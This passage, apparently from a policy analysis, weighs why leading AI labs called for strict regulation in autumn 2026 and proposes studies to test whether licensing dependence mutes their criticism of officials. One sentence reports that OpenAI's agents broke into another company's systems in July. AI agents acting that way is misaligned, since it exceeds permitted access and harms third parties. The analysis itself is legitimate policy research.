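Google was consistent about foreign rules. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* reports that Google told the White House in March 2025 that governments should generally not require regulatory checks on AI model development, and that it wanted trade agreements to reflect this. Two years earlier, it had lobbied in Brussels against strict duties for general-purpose models. Anthropic's message to investors, that it expected to keep speaking out on policy, also matched its public position.

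### Why companies asked for rules in autumn 2026

VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on AI. Ya Libnan's repost of their column, *AI leaders beg* (2026), gives the details. Amodei wanted Congress to require independent audits and let the government block the training or release of a model. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

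All three companies still depended on the executive branch. Since June, officials had also shown that they could stop or delay a model's release, so labs had more to fear than in 2025. The strong claim that dependence silences companies is therefore wrong. Brockman's signature also counts against the idea that companies were keeping to a bargain with Trump, because he and his wife had given $25 million to the president's main super PAC 14 months earlier.

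New evidence of risk is the simplest explanation. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both built models that could find serious software flaws, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Ya Libnan also reports that many employees at both companies thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of that account. The July break-in may have strengthened the change but can't have started it, because OpenAI had already published its plan for mandatory testing on 2 June.

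Anthropic also made a sacrifice. Amodei said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He called the delay "very substantial" in a field where leading American labs were rarely more than a few months apart. A delay is better evidence of real concern than an essay, although Anthropic chose how long to delay and outsiders can't easily check what it would otherwise have done.

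Politics had also changed. The Business Times notes that the Democrats' victories in November and public anxiety about AI had made safety legislation more likely. Companies that expect a law have a reason to help write it. But before the election, on 10 September, The Next Web reported that OpenAI wanted Congress to require evaluations before deployment, and Amodei published the first part of his call two days later. The companies may have expected the Democrats to win, so the timing is only weak evidence against a political explanation.

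Investors do not seem to have held Anthropic back. Amodei made his September call shortly before the company filed to sell shares, and his November call 11 days after the sale. The shares rose more than 10% on the day of the second essay, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the essay.

The autumn statements are still consistent with a weaker version of the dependence hypothesis. The labs published within hours of one another, which made speaking safer because officials can't easily withhold licences from every leading lab. The White House had also moved towards safety measures with its June order and September accord. Asking Congress for a law is safer than attacking the president, and a law that lets the government stop models would add to officials' power. The statements still carried some political risk, since Sacks, who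 co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected to Amodei's plan.

If silence supports the hypothesis and speaking can be explained away, no evidence can count against it. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to specify beforehand when they expect a dependent company to speak and when they expect it to stay quiet.

### Studies that could do better

The most direct study would set dated licence decisions against dated statements. For each company and month, researchers could estimate

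C = βP + company effect + month effect,

where C is the share of a company's policy statements that criticise the administration, and P is 1 if the company has an important approval pending and 0 if it does not. A negative β would mean that companies criticise less while they wait. This resembles the study of Argentine newspapers and has the same blind spot for restraint that every company shares.

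If a company normally criticised officials in 20% of its statements but did so in only 10% while awaiting approval, researchers would need about 200 statements from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Labs publish far fewer detailed policy statements than that, and statements by the same company aren't independent. Licence applications are also normally confidential, and the applicant is often Nvidia or a cloud company rather than the lab that will use the chips.

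Researchers could instead study changes that affected some companies but not others. On 10 July 2026, for example, eight US companies gained standing permission to receive advanced chips in the UAE. If waiting for licences had kept them quiet, they should have become more critical than companies left off the list. But much else happened in AI policy that summer, so the result would be hard to interpret.

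The expiry of G42's permission, due on 6 April 2027, offers a cleaner test. OpenAI is a tenant on G42's campus, while Google and Meta have no known stake in it. If fear of losing those chips affects what OpenAI says, its criticism of officials should drop relative to Google's and Meta's in the months before the expiry, and the gap should narrow once the matter is settled. Researchers could publish that prediction now, along with their rules for coding criticism. One company's behaviour over a few months would still be only modest evidence.

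Comparing what companies say in private and in public would better show what they hold back. Emails and letters to officials are sometimes available under freedom of information laws, which Tran and colleagues used to request 146 comments that agencies had not published. If a lab praised voluntary testing in public but privately warned the Commerce Department that it was inadequate, that would be good evidence that the lab was softening its public statements. If its private letters were as mild as its public statements, the lab might agree with the policy or be careful in both.

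Tran and colleagues found that, for the same length of text, trade associations cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as individual businesses did and government sources 2.3 times as often. They suggest that companies and their associations divide the work. Researchers could check whether associations also make the criticisms that their members avoid. If so, they would still have to rule out the simpler explanation that associations employ more specialists in regulation.

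Litigation can produce documents that companies would never publish. Anthropic's lawsuits made public the Pentagon's internal memo and emails, which revealed some of the officials' reasoning. To learn how companies reason, researchers would need drafts of their submissions and the comments on them. A note in which an employee told a colleague to remove a criticism until a licence was granted would be stronger evidence than any word count. But courts usually protect lawyers' advice from disclosure, and companies that expect lawsuits put less in writing.

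Former policy staff could explain what the documents leave out. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences US policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting and 13 mentioned advocacy. A study of dependence would instead have to ask how the government influences companies.

Interviewers should separately ask two people who worked on the same submission which sentences the company removed, who wanted them removed and what reason that person gave. General questions about fear would produce general answers, like the anonymous remark about companies "walking on eggshells". Former staff may resent their old employer or be bound by confidentiality agreements, so two matching accounts would be stronger evidence than one. Interviewers should also ask about submissions from the Biden years. If staff removed criticisms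 of Biden's officials just as often, companies' caution would have less to do with Trump than with needing something from whoever is in office.
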